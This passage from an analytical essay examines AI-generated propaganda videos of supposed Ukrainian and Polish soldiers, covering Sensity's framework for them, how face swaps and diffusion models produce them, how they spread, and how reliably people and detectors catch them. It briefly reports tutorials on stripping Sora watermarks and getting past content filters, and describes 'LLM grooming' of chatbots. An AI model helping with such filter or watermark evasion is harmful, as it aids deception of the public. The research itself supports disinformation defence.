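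Manufactured identity is the best candidate for an essential link in the chain, because a soldier's complaints should lose much of their force if viewers know he doesn't exist. But Sensity also holds that the videos can wear soldiers down "without requiring belief in the content's factual accuracy". If that is right, exposing the speaker as fake won't reliably break the chain. If it's wrong, exposure could work well, but Sensity would need to revise its theory of how the videos affect people.

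There is also little reason to think that viewers see the steps in order. Someone scrolling through TikTok sees whatever the recommendation system serves. If each clip carried one step, all six steps were equally common and the feed were random, a viewer would need about 15 clips on average to see all six, and 36 to see them in the right order. A soldier who watches war videos every evening might see that many, but a viewer in Lyon who sees two clips in a month won't. The clip with the raised hands, however, carries most of the steps at once.

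A strict sequence is easier to imagine when one system talks to one person. Guillory, Borsky and Guingrich have proposed a kill chain for humanlike AI agents, which they think could lead a user through stages of emotional influence. A chatbot can wait for a reply and adjust, but the maker of a TikTok clip can only look at views and comments, and can't make a particular viewer watch the next instalment.

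Sensity could answer that the order is logical, since people need a speaker before they can sympathize with him and usually need a reason before they accept surrender. This is a reasonable description of an argument, and propaganda often takes that form. But the original kill chain was useful to defenders because breaking one stage stopped the attack, whereas people who find one premise of an argument weak can reach the same conclusion from another.

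### Can analysts read intent from a video?

The framework describes the videos' messages, but Sensity also makes claims about their purposes. For instance, Sensity says that videos for troops are "not designed to incite rebellion". A video alone can't establish this, because a clip in which soldiers denounce their officers might be meant to cause a mutiny, to cause mild fatigue, or to get a million views.

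The third possibility is serious. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated*, found at least 11 accounts that mainly posted AI-generated videos of American service members, many of them crying or in misery. The videos had 29.6 million views in total. In one, an invented woman in the snow tells her parents that she is freezing and then asks, "Do I earn your follow and your thumbs up yet?" Until that last line, she fits manufactured identity and emotional grievance, as the Ukrainian conscript does. Daniel Schiff, a professor of technology policy, told Tuquero that economic motives drive many of these accounts. GADMO's *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026), an investigation by Agence France-Presse for a German-Austrian fact-checking network, quotes a NewsGuard analyst who thinks that some users may also be trying to earn money from the Ukrainian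 clips.

A video's content doesn't show which side it serves. GADMO also describes apparently AI-made clips on pro-Ukrainian TikTok channels, in which supposed Russian soldiers complain about bad equipment and wonder why they are fighting. An analyst could apply the same steps to these clips.

The Institute for the Study of War thinks that some Russian units may have published faked videos of Russian flags over villages that Russia hasn't taken to convince their own superiors that they had met a deadline. A Russian source claimed that a general had dismissed two commanders after their regiment published AI-altered footage. Such a video looks like a message of situational hopelessness for Ukrainians, and it could demoralize them even if the people who made it only wanted to protect their careers.

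Writers on the Ukrainian side sometimes skip this problem. *A unit in a swamp, a soldier without a name* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news outlet ArmyInform, examined one clip of an abandoned soldier, posted by a new TikTok account with no history. It gave good reasons to think the clip was synthetic. It then listed four aims of Russian psychological operations, including distrust of the leadership and emotional exhaustion, but gave no evidence about who had posted the clip. The aims are plausible, but the article inferred them from how such a clip could be useful.

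Sensity created the narrative kill chain to describe clips it had collected, and nothing in its public summaries suggests that anyone in Russia plans videos with these six steps. The Cipher Brief, however, treated the framework as Russia's own. It called the kill chain a new name for the "operational method" of a Russian doctrine and warned that "the operating manual is published".

The uneven spread of messages across audiences in Sensity's matrix would be informative if analysts identified each video's audience from independent evidence, such as its language, its captions or where it first appeared. If they decided that a surrender video was for soldiers because it was about surrender, the pattern would result from how they sorted the videos. Sensity doesn't explain in its web summaries which method they used.

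A video's place in Sensity's matrix depends on who watches it. Sensity treats surrender chiefly as a message for Ukrainian troops, but most of the videos of mass surrender near Pokrovsk had captions in foreign languages, and the Center judged that they were for international audiences, according to RBC-Ukraine. DW found the video of the crying conscript in a dozen languages, and the most popular copy, with at least 1.8 million views, was on a Hungarian account on X. Euronews (2025) reported that Sensity had examined clips from the account behind that video in November 2025, so it may well be in the dataset. A Hungarian might take the clip as proof that the war is hopeless, while a Ukrainian mother might take it as a reason to distrust the draft office.

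The matrix also has no column for Russian audiences. Christopher Nehring, a disinformation researcher, told GADMO that the videos partly serve to frame the war for Russians. The same investigation cites research by the firm OpenMinds on Telegram channels that pose as Ukrainian. According to that research, the channels now do less to influence Ukrainians than to show Russians a simulated Ukrainian opposition. One of the channels had spread clips of this kind. The NewsGuard analyst, however, thought the heavy use of TikTok and YouTube pointed to viewers outside Russia. Different clips could be aimed at different audiences.

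### What the framework is good for

The best defence of the framework is that its six headings are useful even if they don't form a chain. Schneier granted that his model might not fit every operation, but thought that "it's important to start somewhere" (Berkman Klein Center, 2019). A government office that faces hundreds of clips a month needs a way to sort them, and six headings are easier to work with than hundreds of separate debunkings. With consistent labels, the Center could notice that surrender videos multiply around a particular battle, or that complaints about food have given way to complaints about officers.

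The headings can also help with planning, because different messages call for different answers. Fact-checkers can expose a false identity. DW found the conscript's real face with a basic facial recognition search and pointed out that Ukraine doesn't conscript men of 23, since the minimum age is 25. A video about missing food is harder to answer. If some real units are short of food, a flat denial would damage trust more than the fake did, so the army would do better to explain what it is doing about supplies. For an invented encirclement, recent footage from the town might be the useful answer. The headings can help in this way even if the steps don't come in order and nobody knows what the maker intended.

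This defence works for the framework as a checklist, if its users remember that real soldiers complain too. A genuine video of a hungry soldier who blames his officers would match the second and third steps. If officials treated that match as a sign of enemy propaganda, they could dismiss the people they most need to hear from. Only the first step separates a fake from a real complaint, and checking it takes forensic work on the video.

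A checklist also needs labels that different people would apply in the same way. Sensity could test this with little effort by having two analysts label the 60 core videos separately, without knowing where each one had appeared, and then comparing the results. If the analysts mostly agreed, and the mix of steps still varied with the language and place of first posting, the claim about tailored messages would be much stronger.

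Nimmo and Hutchins's approach looks more promising for stopping the videos. Someone has to obtain an account before posting from it and make a clip before others can copy it. These steps do happen in a fixed order, and platforms and AI companies can observe at least some of them.

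## How are the videos made, and how do they reach viewers?

Most of the clips that journalists have traced are short, were made with AI tools that anyone can use, and first appeared on anonymous accounts. Their makers didn't need actors, a film crew or an existing audience. In 2022, the people behind the Zelensky deepfake hacked a news website and a television channel to spread it. By November 2025, an anonymous TikTok account could draw more than two million views with one clip of an AI-generated soldier.

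### Face swaps, generated people and synthetic voices

In the face swaps that Sensity AI observed, the makers put the faces of Russian "actors" on Ukrainian soldiers. A classic face-swap program is trained on many pictures of two people, say a soldier and a streamer. An encoder learns to reduce either face to a compact description of its pose, expression and lighting, and two decoders learn to draw the faces from such descriptions, one for each person. To make the swap, the program encodes the soldier's face in each frame and uses the streamer's decoder to draw the streamer with the soldier's expression. Software then blends the new face into the picture. Many newer programs skip the long training and work from a single photograph.

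A face swap requires suitable footage, and the maker can only show what is in that footage. AI can also alter other parts of real footage. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian sources use videos altered this way to claim villages that Russia has not taken.

The second technique Sensity describes is generating an entire person, such as an invented soldier or member of the public who gives an interview. Sensity attributes these faces to generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator estimates how likely a picture is to be a real photograph rather than a generated one. With training, the discriminator gets better at telling the two apart, and the generator gets better at producing pictures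 that pass as real. If training goes well, the discriminator's estimate ends up close to 50% for every picture because it can no longer distinguish them. The maker then needs only the generator, which produces a new face in one pass.

Most current text-to-video tools rely on diffusion instead. During training, a program mixes random noise into real video according to a simple formula:

noisy video = *a* × clean video + *b* × noise, where *a*² + *b*² = 1

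When *a* is near 1, the video is almost clean, and when *a* is near 0, it is almost pure noise. A neural network takes the noisy version and learns to estimate the noise. Once it can do this at every noise level, it can generate a video by starting with pure noise, removing a little of what it estimates to be noise, and repeating, often dozens of times, until a video appears. The written prompt steers each step. The model also works on many frames together, which helps a face stay the same from one moment to the next.

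GANs became famous for still portraits, so someone who uses one to make a portrait of an invented soldier still has to animate it and put it in a trench. A text-to-video model can produce the man, the trench and the movement from one description. It needs far more computing power per second of video, but the company that runs the model supplies that.

Sensity's attribution to GANs therefore looks incomplete. Some clips in its collection, especially older ones, may well contain GAN-generated faces. But many of the best-known fakes carry the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and OpenAI described the original Sora as a diffusion model. Sensity may have used a stock definition of generated faces in a text for the general public.

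The third technique is voice synthesis. A speech model turns a written script into speech, using either an invented voice or an imitation of a particular person's voice, which requires a recording of that person. The voice is the easiest part of a clip to replace, although the lips may no longer match a new script.

These categories overlap in practice. The best-known clip, which shows a tearful "conscript" with a Russian streamer's face, looks like a face swap, but the detection tool Hive Moderation classified both the picture and the sound as Sora output when the Kyiv Independent tested it. A model that accepts reference material can generate a scene with a real person's likeness already in it, and a maker can also swap a face in afterwards. It is hard to tell from the finished clip which method was used.

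### The crying soldiers of late 2025

The wave of videos began in early November 2025, while Russian troops were closing in on Pokrovsk, a logistics hub in eastern Ukraine. Pro-Russian users were already declaring victory there, and the clips illustrated that claim. On 5 November, a post on X announced that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were surrendering in the city. Malashenko (2025) points out in *Sora Videos Of Ukrainian Soldiers Surrendering In Pokrovsk* that the clips used as evidence still showed the watermark of an AI tool.

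Scroll.media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Is Being Used to Create Anti-Ukrainian Deepfakes* reports that NBC News collected 21 AI-made or AI-altered clips of supposed Ukrainian soldiers from YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and X. All 21 showed soldiers unwilling to fight or ready to give up. At least half carried a small Sora 2 logo, sometimes under a block of text or partly hidden. Only eight included spoken Ukrainian, and in most of the others the soldiers spoke Russian. NBC's reporters could make similar clips themselves, with soldiers who cried, complained of forced service or raised their hands beside white flags, so an ordinary user could have made the originals.

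The share of Sora clips could be an underestimate or an overestimate. Free tools remove the logo, so more of the 21 may have come from Sora. But clips with a visible logo are the easiest to recognise as fake, so a sample of recognised fakes will contain too many of them. NBC is more likely to have missed clips from other generators or more careful makers.

Many Ukrainians speak Russian, so a Russian-speaking soldier isn't a mistake in itself. But Ukrainian would have been the safer choice if the main aim had been to reach Ukrainians, and Sensity reports that clips for civilians often use it. The spoken language makes no difference to viewers who read subtitles in German or Greek. NBC's sample fits a foreign audience, or a Russian one, at least as well as a Ukrainian one.

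DW's *Videos of crying Ukrainian soldiers are fake* (2025) traced the clip of the crying conscript. A reverse image search showed that users had posted it hundreds of times. The face belongs to Vladimir Ivanov, a streamer from St Petersburg who calls himself Kussia88 and has more than 1.3 million followers on Twitch. The clip seems to have first appeared on @fantomoko, the deleted TikTok account with dozens of crying soldiers.

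Ivanov didn't answer DW's questions, but on Telegram he reacted sarcastically to the suggestion that he was involved. The face of Aleksei Gubanov, a critic of Putin who lives in New York, also appeared regularly on the account. Gubanov told DW that he had "absolutely no connection" to the clips and had not agreed to them.

The two men are a strange choice for a campaign whose soldiers are meant to seem authentic, because both are well known to Russian internet users, who were the people most likely to spot the fake. Myth Detector's *How Sora-Generated Videos Are Used to Discredit Ukrainian Soldiers* names a third streamer, T2X2, and describes a @fantomoko clip in which the soldier cries red tears. The maker may have started with an in-joke for fans of Russian streamers, and the clips then reached people who had never heard of them. Or he may have used these faces because plenty of footage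 of them was available. Either way, the clips worked on foreigners, who had no reason to recognise the streamers.

The broadest of the three investigations was the one that Agence France-Presse (AFP) published through GADMO in January 2026. AFP looked at more than 70 accounts that had shared AI-made videos and images of this kind in German, French, Polish or Slovak. It examined how the accounts presented the material and traced some of the clips back towards their origin. Its main findings about production and spread were these:

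- Most of the supposed phone footage from the front appeared to come from Sora 2, and some of the still images came from tools such as Google's Nano Banana Pro.
- Sora 2 had not officially launched in Europe, but many people there used it through workarounds. AFP also found numerous tutorials, especially in Russian, on removing the watermark and avoiding the content filters.
- The clips had spread well beyond the four languages. AFP found posts in languages from Greek to Polish, and print media in Russian and Serbian had picked up the material.
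- Some accounts faked a local identity. One called itself "Orc from Kharkov", with the Russian name of a Ukrainian city near the front. AFP's disinformation reporter thought it very unlikely that anyone would run so conspicuous an account from there, given how hard the authorities search for saboteurs.

AFP chose accounts because they had shared the clips, so the study can't show how common such accounts are or how many Germans or Poles saw the material. The study is good evidence that the same few scenes spread across Europe with new captions, but much weaker evidence about what people in Ukraine were watching, since none of the four languages is Ukrainian.

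The three investigations also overlap. Gubanov's face appears in all of them, and both DW and AFP traced clips to @fantomoko. Their findings corroborate one another on how particular clips were made, but they aren't three separate discoveries of a large number of videos.

In December, another wave of TikTok clips showed AI-generated soldiers at different points along the front describing collapsing defences, Russian troops on their flanks and indifferent commanders, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers on TikTok* (2025). The January clips about missing food and equipment continued the series. European fact-checkers saw a wider rise in AI-related cases in the same months. Of the 1,605 fact-checks that the European Digital Media Observatory's network published in December 2025, 252 involved AI, a record 16%, up from 14% in November.

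Videos of crying soldiers are unusually well suited to current AI generators, which work best with a short scene, one or two people and a plain background. A typical clip needs only a man in the back of a truck saying a sentence or two. Real footage from the front is often shaky and badly lit, so a fake can look that way without seeming odd, which hides errors that would stand out in an advertisement. Once one clip works, the maker can change the face and the words and keep the rest. PolitiFact noticed that accounts posting videos of crying American soldiers also often reuse one type of background and one script.

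### From an anonymous account to the Pravda network

Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that Sensity found the clips it analysed spread in a consistent way. Someone uploads a video to TikTok or Telegram from a new or anonymous account. If it starts to attract views, likes and comments, other users repost it on X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Pro-Russian military bloggers or pro-Kremlin sites such as the Pravda network then pick up the story.

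The Pravda network consists of hundreds of websites that automatically translate and republish material from Russian and pro-Russian sources. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed it. *How Information Warfare Approaches Have Evolved* (2025), an article from the Ukrainian civil-society organisation CEDEM, reports that the network now relies more on Telegram and less on traditional websites. Once a clip is on a pro-Russian Telegram channel, the last step of the route is therefore easy, because the network already takes material from such channels.

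This step can also help the clip's claims reach people for longer. A TikTok video drops out of feeds within days, but an article about "Ukrainian soldiers surrendering" can stay online in many languages, and search engines and chatbots may find it. CEDEM calls the deliberate use of this effect "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots. In an Institute for Strategic Dialogue test cited by GADMO, almost a fifth of chatbot answers cited sources attributable to the Russian state. The test didn't cover these videos, though, and a chatbot that cites a Russian source won't necessarily repeat its claims.

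Other accounts of how the videos spread differ from Sensity's. According to the Center, as summarised by CEDEM, networks of anonymous accounts mass-upload clips to TikTok, the platform recommends the most emotional ones, and these then spread to Telegram, X and Facebook. Sensity, by contrast, says the videos may start on Telegram. All 21 of NBC's clips began on TikTok or YouTube Shorts, so YouTube can also come first. Ukrainian investigators at the Molfar Intelligence Institute list the simultaneous upload of identical videos to five platforms as a typical sign of AI propaganda, in which case no platform comes first.

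Probably all of these happen. An organised operation would have little reason to wait for a clip to succeed on TikTok before posting it on Facebook, since uploading is free. A lone maker might post it once and leave strangers to copy it. Sensity's route could then describe fairly well how a lone maker's clips reach the Pravda network, but describe poorly how an organised operation's clips get there. If researchers could see the original upload times before the accounts vanish, the order of the posts might help them tell the two apart.

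*Крос-платформне поширення дезінформації* (2026), the most careful study of movement between platforms, gives little support to simple accounts of how content spreads from one to another. For the study, Pavlo Burdiak and Oleksandr Monastyrskyi of CEDEM examined more than 10,000 Telegram and TikTok posts from September to December 2025, when the videos of crying soldiers appeared. They began with the hypothesis that Telegram channels and TikTok accounts form a network that passes disinformation along. They used an AI tool from LetsData to find and sort posts on eight themes, such as mobilisation and relations within the army, then checked the material by hand. If two posts were similar but had no link, identical footage or clear order in time to connect them, they counted the posts as parallel versions of a story, not as a transfer.

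They found that ideas often appeared first on Telegram and then became emotional and visual on TikTok. One example is a claim that the effectiveness of Patriot air-defence systems had fallen from 42% to 6%. The Telegram channel MediaKiller presented it as an analysis, citing a former senior officer and explaining how Russia had modernised its missiles. On TikTok, the two numbers appeared over a short video of a Ukrainian city. In another case, within ten minutes, ten Telegram channels posted the same or nearly the same quotation about mobilising women. The quotation came from a fairly neutral interview, and TikTok bloggers were reacting to it the next day.

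Content rarely moved directly from one platform to the other. Usually, people took the idea and remade it for their own followers. The researchers found some links between accounts but no grounds to describe a coordinated network across the two platforms. Most of the harmful posts they examined used true information out of context.

They also tested whether AI-generated or semi-automated content makes harmful stories spread more intensively on TikTok, but could not confirm it because their material contained too few posts that were reliably AI-made. That small number is surprising for the autumn of 2025. Synthetic clips may have been only a small part of the hostile material that Ukrainians saw, even while the clips were drawing millions of views elsewhere. Or the method may have missed them, since LetsData's coverage depended on actors it had already classified, and a TikTok account that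 opens in October and disappears in November could easily fall outside it. The researchers warn that their sample isn't representative and that the result doesn't rule out a link.

### What recommendation systems add

TikTok's recommendation system can push a clip from an unknown account into the feeds of strangers. Meduza's *The platform where bot farms are still effective* (2025), a summary of an investigation by Ukrainska Pravda, gives this as the main reason TikTok is useful to Russian bot farms. On a social network that shows people mainly what their friends post, a new account without followers reaches nobody. TikTok also had 17 million users in Ukraine, compared with 13.9 million for Facebook and 12 million for Instagram.

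In outline, a recommendation system shows a new clip to a small group and measures how they respond, for instance whether they watch to the end, comment or share. If the response is good, the clip goes to a larger group. Platforms keep the details secret, but a simplified example shows why view counts vary so much. Suppose a clip starts with 300 viewers. If each round of recommendations reaches 0.9 times as many people as the last, the clip fades out after about 3,000 views in total. If each round reaches 1.5 times as many, it has about two million after 20 rounds. The second clip might differ from the first in little more than a face that viewers find slightly more moving.

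The views for @fantomoko follow much the same pattern. Its top four clips had at least 5.2 million views combined. Even if it had posted 60 others with 5,000 views each, those would make up only about 5% of its total. A maker who can't predict which clip will become popular has a good reason to post dozens, and AI generators make that easy.

This fits poorly with Cavalli's remark that no single clip needs to go viral, since on this account almost everyone who saw any of the clips saw one of the four that did. Sensity AI could reply that its theory concerns repetition, and that a soldier who sees ten obscure clips may be more affected than a Hungarian who sees one famous clip. Recommendation systems could cause that repetition, because someone who watches one crying soldier to the end is likely to be shown another. But view counts don't show whether 50,000 views came from 50,000 people or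 from 5,000 people who watched ten clips each, and outside researchers generally lack the platform data needed to find out.

Reposts give a video another chance to reach viewers. The Hungarian copy of the crying conscript video on X apparently drew more views than the TikTok original. The person who reposts a clip also chooses the caption, so the same ten seconds can support a story about forced mobilisation in one country and a story about a collapsing front in another. After TikTok removed the clips that NBC found, copies kept circulating on X and Facebook.

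Makers can also try to influence the system's first measurements. Molfar describes a practice that Ukrainian investigators call "warming", in which empty, stolen or foreign-language accounts give a new video hundreds of views and likes and post similar comments within hours. In the example above, a few hundred fake reactions would matter little to a clip that already had a million views, but they could get a weak one past the first rounds. Warming also means that some of the reported views do not represent real viewers.

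None of this requires a state, and channels that only want advertising money benefit from the same recommendations. On 2 January 2026, for example, a YouTube channel called Expert News falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. The channel was part of a network of AI-made channels that DFRLab found. The network's videos had nearly two billion views in total, far more than even the most successful video of a crying soldier.

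### How the format changed in 2026

By early 2026, makers were applying the same method to other characters. In the fake street interviews, a reporter asks supposed passers-by about the war, mobilisation or peace talks. Ukrinform's *Russia spreading fake TikTok videos* reports, citing the Center, that the clips share one visual style and that every person who answers is pessimistic. The interviewees call the war senseless, accuse the government of blocking peace and see no need to retake occupied territory. The Center reported that detection tools had confirmed the clips were entirely AI-generated.

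A fake street interview has two advantages over a video of a lone soldier. It resembles an opinion poll, so five invented people seem to show what the country thinks. It is also easier to generate, because each person appears only once, for a few seconds, and the model doesn't have to keep a face consistent for long. Its weakness is that everyone interviewed is pessimistic, while real street interviews nearly always include someone who disagrees or refuses to talk.

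Other videos show AI-generated children. According to UNN's *Russia scales up distribution of AI-generated manipulative videos featuring children on TikTok*, the Center at first saw only isolated clips, then identified a network of anonymous accounts posting them. The Center judged that the clips were meant to demoralise soldiers. A child can't report on the state of the front, so the clips presumably rely on guilt or homesickness.

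In the spring, clips appeared with figures whose words carry weight because of the group they belong to. The Ukrainian outlet Hromadske investigated three of them with LetsData and Molfar, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake Ukrainians* (2026) reports the results:

| Date and platform | Speaker | Message | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2026, TikTok | A soldier | Zelensky won't stop the war until nobody is left in the trenches, villages or cities | 425,000 |
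| 1 May 2026, TikTok | A rabbi | Draft dodgers should lose their citizenship, and Ukraine belongs to "us, real Ukrainians" | 557,000 |
| 7 May 2026, Facebook | A soldier | Politicians build villas on the Riviera while soldiers die | More than 915,000 |

The rabbi clip is the most calculated of the three. It draws on the antisemitic idea that Jews control Ukraine. Euromaidan Press points out that Ukrainians may take it as proof of Jewish arrogance, while Russians may take the angry reactions as proof of Ukrainian antisemitism. Making it also required some knowledge of Ukraine's internal quarrels, which the clip of the crying conscript didn't.

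The three clips can't establish that production has become industrial, although Euromaidan Press presents them as a sign of it. There are too few of them, and the investigators chose them because they had gone viral. They do show that the format could still reach large audiences half a year after fact-checkers in several countries had exposed the videos of crying soldiers. The most successful clip came from a Facebook page called "Soldier's Truth", not TikTok, so a page with a convincing name may bring in viewers as TikTok's recommendations did for @fantomoko.

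In July the videos switched to supposed Polish soldiers, who in interview-style clips called Ukrainians ungrateful, blamed refugees for crime and brought up the Volhynia massacres, in which Ukrainian nationalists killed Poles during the Second World War. They also attacked the European Union and the Polish government. The clips spread on YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. One YouTube channel had posted more than 50, and the most popular reached nearly 300,000 views, according to Polskie Radio's *AI-generated videos of fake ‘Polish soldiers’ bashing Ukraine spark disinformation alarm* (2026).

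The timing fits Poland's commemoration of the massacres on 11 July. In the weeks around that date, the makers of such videos could count on an audience already thinking about the killings. Shortly before the anniversary, a TikTok account posing as a Ukrainian outlet on drone warfare spread a deepfake of a real Ukrainian commander. Polskie Radio reported that the Center judged the video was meant to stir up hostility between Ukrainians and Poles.

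In October 2025, before the crying conscript video, Polish television reported on a clip in which fake Polish soldiers called for the seizure of Lviv. The clip carried the watermark of Veo, Google's video model. The main change after that was in quantity, from one clip to a channel with more than 50.

In fake videos of Polish soldiers, NASK, a Polish state research institute, found phrases that read like literal translations from Russian, stray Cyrillic letters, and uniforms closer to Russian and Belarusian ones than to Polish ones. Mokrzanowska (2026), in *„Polscy żołnierze” na fałszywych nagraniach. Eksperci wydali pilne ostrzeżenie*, gives examples of the language mistakes. One soldier speaks of "facety" from the border guard, where a Pole would normally use "faceci" for "guys", and others use nicknames for Ukrainians that sound unnatural in Polish. A maker who doesn't speak Polish can't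 catch such mistakes, and the video generator doesn't flag them.

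## How can anyone tell that a war video is synthetic?

The best proof that a video is fake is the original footage or the real person whose face was used, but investigators can only find these if the maker started from real footage or a real face. When a soldier is fully generated, people have to rely on visible errors, detection software, and checks on the story and the account behind the clip. All of these can fail, and detectors make far more mistakes on clips from social media than their sellers' figures suggest.

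### Visible errors

Some errors are visible without special tools, such as a helmet that changes shape when the head turns or a shadow that falls the wrong way. ArmyInform argued that the clip of the abandoned soldier was synthetic partly because his face hardly moved, he never blinked and his lips didn't match the speech. The Institute for the Study of War describes a clip from July 2026 in which a Russian soldier with improbable body proportions raises a flag on the edge of Bilyi Kolodyaz, in Kharkiv region, and suddenly disappears. In a clip from August, a flag melts into a roof.

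A melting flag is strong evidence that a video is synthetic, because cameras don't normally produce that fault. A stiff face is much weaker evidence, since a real man who is exhausted or reading from a card can look the same for ten seconds. Under the rules for labelling suspicious videos in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), lips that roughly follow the sound but don't look crisp or natural point to AI, while lips that are completely out of sync may just mean that someone dubbed a real video.

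A clip without visible errors could still be synthetic, because its makers can throw away bad takes. The Institute for the Study of War has also noticed that makers pan, zoom and cut so that a generated soldier is only briefly in view.

### How well do people spot fakes?

In Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues' *DF26* (2026), an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, labelled silent five-second clips of people speaking as real or fake. The fakes came from seven recent video models. The volunteers correctly labelled 76% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes.

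The volunteers caught 52.6% of the fake clips, which the paper describes as barely above chance. That is slightly too harsh. They also called 24% of the real clips fake, so if they had seen no difference between real and fake, they would have caught only about 24% of the fakes. They did about that badly with one model, LTX 2.3 working from a real first frame, where they caught 25.2%.

The same volunteers did better on two collections of mostly older kinds of deepfake, where they caught 74.5% and 69.8%. Animated portraits raised those averages, but the volunteers caught only 20 of 46 clips made with InSwapper, a face-swap program. Face swaps like those in the soldier videos therefore aren't necessarily easier to spot than generated people.

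The test was harder than spotting fakes on TikTok because the volunteers had no sound, caption or account name to go on, but easier because they knew they were looking for fakes and could replay each clip up to ten times.

Military experience may not help much in spotting synthetic videos. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* reports an account from a company that sells detectors. In a NATO exercise in late 2025, experienced planners repeatedly ignored accurate reports in favour of one fabricated news video and ordered an attack on a fictional region. The account omits the number of planners, and they were working under time pressure, so their mistake may reflect haste more than an inability to recognise fakes.

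### Reverse image and face searches

A reverse image search looks for other copies of a frame, and a face search looks for other pictures of the same person. DW used both on the video of the crying conscript and matched his face to a Russian streamer's. A match like this is better evidence than a software score because anyone can compare the two pictures. If the search turns up the original footage, people can also see what the maker changed.

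A failed search shows very little, because the clip may be fully generated or may be a real soldier's only post. Chandra and colleagues marked images as "unknown" when a search found no match and there were no other clues, and they left unknown items out of their collection. This rule is sensible, but it means the collection contains only items that people could identify as real or synthetic. A fact-checker may not be able to do the same with a new clip from the front.

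### Why a correct location isn't enough

Geolocation means working out where a camera was by matching buildings, roads and treelines with maps or satellite images. It is good at exposing false captions, for instance when a video labelled as Pokrovsk shows another town. It doesn't help with a video of a man in the back of a truck if no landmarks are visible.

Geolocation also fails when someone adds a fake figure to genuine footage. Suppose a Russian blogger has real footage of a Ukrainian-held village and uses a video model to add a soldier with a flag. An analyst compares the roofs with satellite images and correctly identifies the village. If the footage were unaltered, this would also show that the soldier was there. Here it only shows where the background was filmed, but the claim that Russia has taken the village depends on the soldier.

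The Institute for the Study of War found that the locations in such videos are often accurate for this reason. It thinks Russian sources probably film frontline villages specifically to give AI models reference material. Several bloggers posted maps or reference points alongside their clips, which invites viewers to confirm the location and check nothing else.

Analysts therefore have to examine the soldier and the flag. They can compare his height with that of a nearby door and his shadow with those of the buildings. They can also check whether a close-up of the soldier and a wide shot of the village show the same scene, because some makers use a cut to make separate scenes look connected. Software was of limited help. It gave a high-confidence result for at least ten of the 35 or more videos the institute suspected, and such tools sometimes miss alterations that a trained observer can see.

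### Does the soldier exist?

If a speaker names a unit, the unit can deny that he serves there, as the 117th Brigade did. A denial is useful, but it doesn't show that the video is synthetic, because the speaker could be an actor. Outsiders also have to trust the brigade, which is part of the army accused in the video.

Most of the invented soldiers give no name. ArmyInform counted the new account and the lack of a confirmed identity or location as evidence against the clip it examined. These signs justify caution, but a real soldier who wants to criticise his commander also has good reason to hide his name and open a new account.

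### What detectors measure

A detector is usually a neural network trained on examples of real and fake media. It looks for traces that generators leave in the pixels, changes between frames that a camera wouldn't produce, or oddities in the sound. For instance, the system in Miyachi and Uys's *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) samples about 16 frames from a video, combines their scores and calls the video fake if the result is above 0.5.

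Some products also examine the file itself, including its timestamps and encoding. Sensity AI's *Forensic Deepfake Detection*, a product page, lists file analysis alongside pixel and voice analysis. File evidence is most useful when investigators have the original file, since platforms re-encode uploaded videos.

A detector's score can be read as the probability that a clip is fake only if someone has checked this on similar clips, but fact-checkers often quote scores as if they were probabilities. In its article on the recruit who seemed mentally ill, Ukrinform cited three results from a service called DeepFake-O-Meter: 99.9% for fake sound, 89.8% for inconsistent pixels and 91.6% for an altered face. These scores come from different programs that look for different things. For the 91.6% to be a probability, about 916 of every 1,000 similar clips with that score would have to be fake.

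Agreement between the three programs strengthens the evidence that the video is synthetic, but only if nobody picked them because they agreed. If five independent detectors each wrongly flag 5% of real clips, about 23% of real clips will be flagged by at least one. Ukrinform also checked the account, which posed as Ukrainian and had posted all five of its videos two days earlier.

### How well do detectors work on real platforms?

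Chandra and colleagues collected videos, audio and images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, and used them to test 22 commercial detection models from seven companies. The best video model was right 78% of the time, the second best 66% and the third 59%. The best audio model reached 89%, but that may be too high, because the researchers used commercial audio detectors to help label some of the difficult recordings. They estimated that trained human analysts would get at least 90% right.

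Newer tests haven't found much better results. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial tools on 173 videos from social media, mostly about American politics. The three video tools were right 77%, 75% and 45% of the time. A program that labeled every video fake would have been right 81.5% of the time, because 141 of the 173 were fake.

The tool that scored 45% was Hive Moderation, which the Kyiv Independent had used on the video of the crying conscript. It missed 93 of the 141 fakes but wrongly flagged only about three of the 32 real videos. (The paper's text reverses the error, but the numbers only add up this way.) On this evidence, Hive's verdict that the conscript video was fake deserves some weight, but a verdict of "real" would have been weak evidence that it was genuine.

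Miyachi and Uys tested their own company's detector, BitMind, on 814 of the videos that Chandra and colleagues had collected. It detected 58% of the fakes and flagged 14% of the real videos as fake. When they made it strict enough to flag only 1% of the real videos, it detected 24% of the fakes. These results are fairly credible because they reflect poorly on a product that Miyachi and Uys have an interest in selling. The same detector caught 80% of about 17,000 AI-generated videos from the summer of 2026, made after its developers had finished training it. It therefore seems to work better on new videos taken straight from generators than on the mixture that people find online.

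Laboratory results from Shykula and colleagues help explain why detectors fail. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real video, so 50% is no better than guessing. The best of nine detectors reached 69.7%, and one fell from 94.3% on an older collection to 49.8%. All nine were trained on a face-swap collection published in 2019. After the researchers retrained the best one on clips from a single modern generator, it reached at least 93% on videos from three commercial generators that were not in its training data. Training it on clips from other generators helped much less or made it worse.

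Out-of-date training is thus a large part of the problem, and a company that retrains its detector often should do better than these nine. CSIRO's *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors* also found that many detectors struggle with fakes unlike those in their training data. Its example is a detector trained on celebrities. Such a detector may be unreliable on a video of an unknown soldier.

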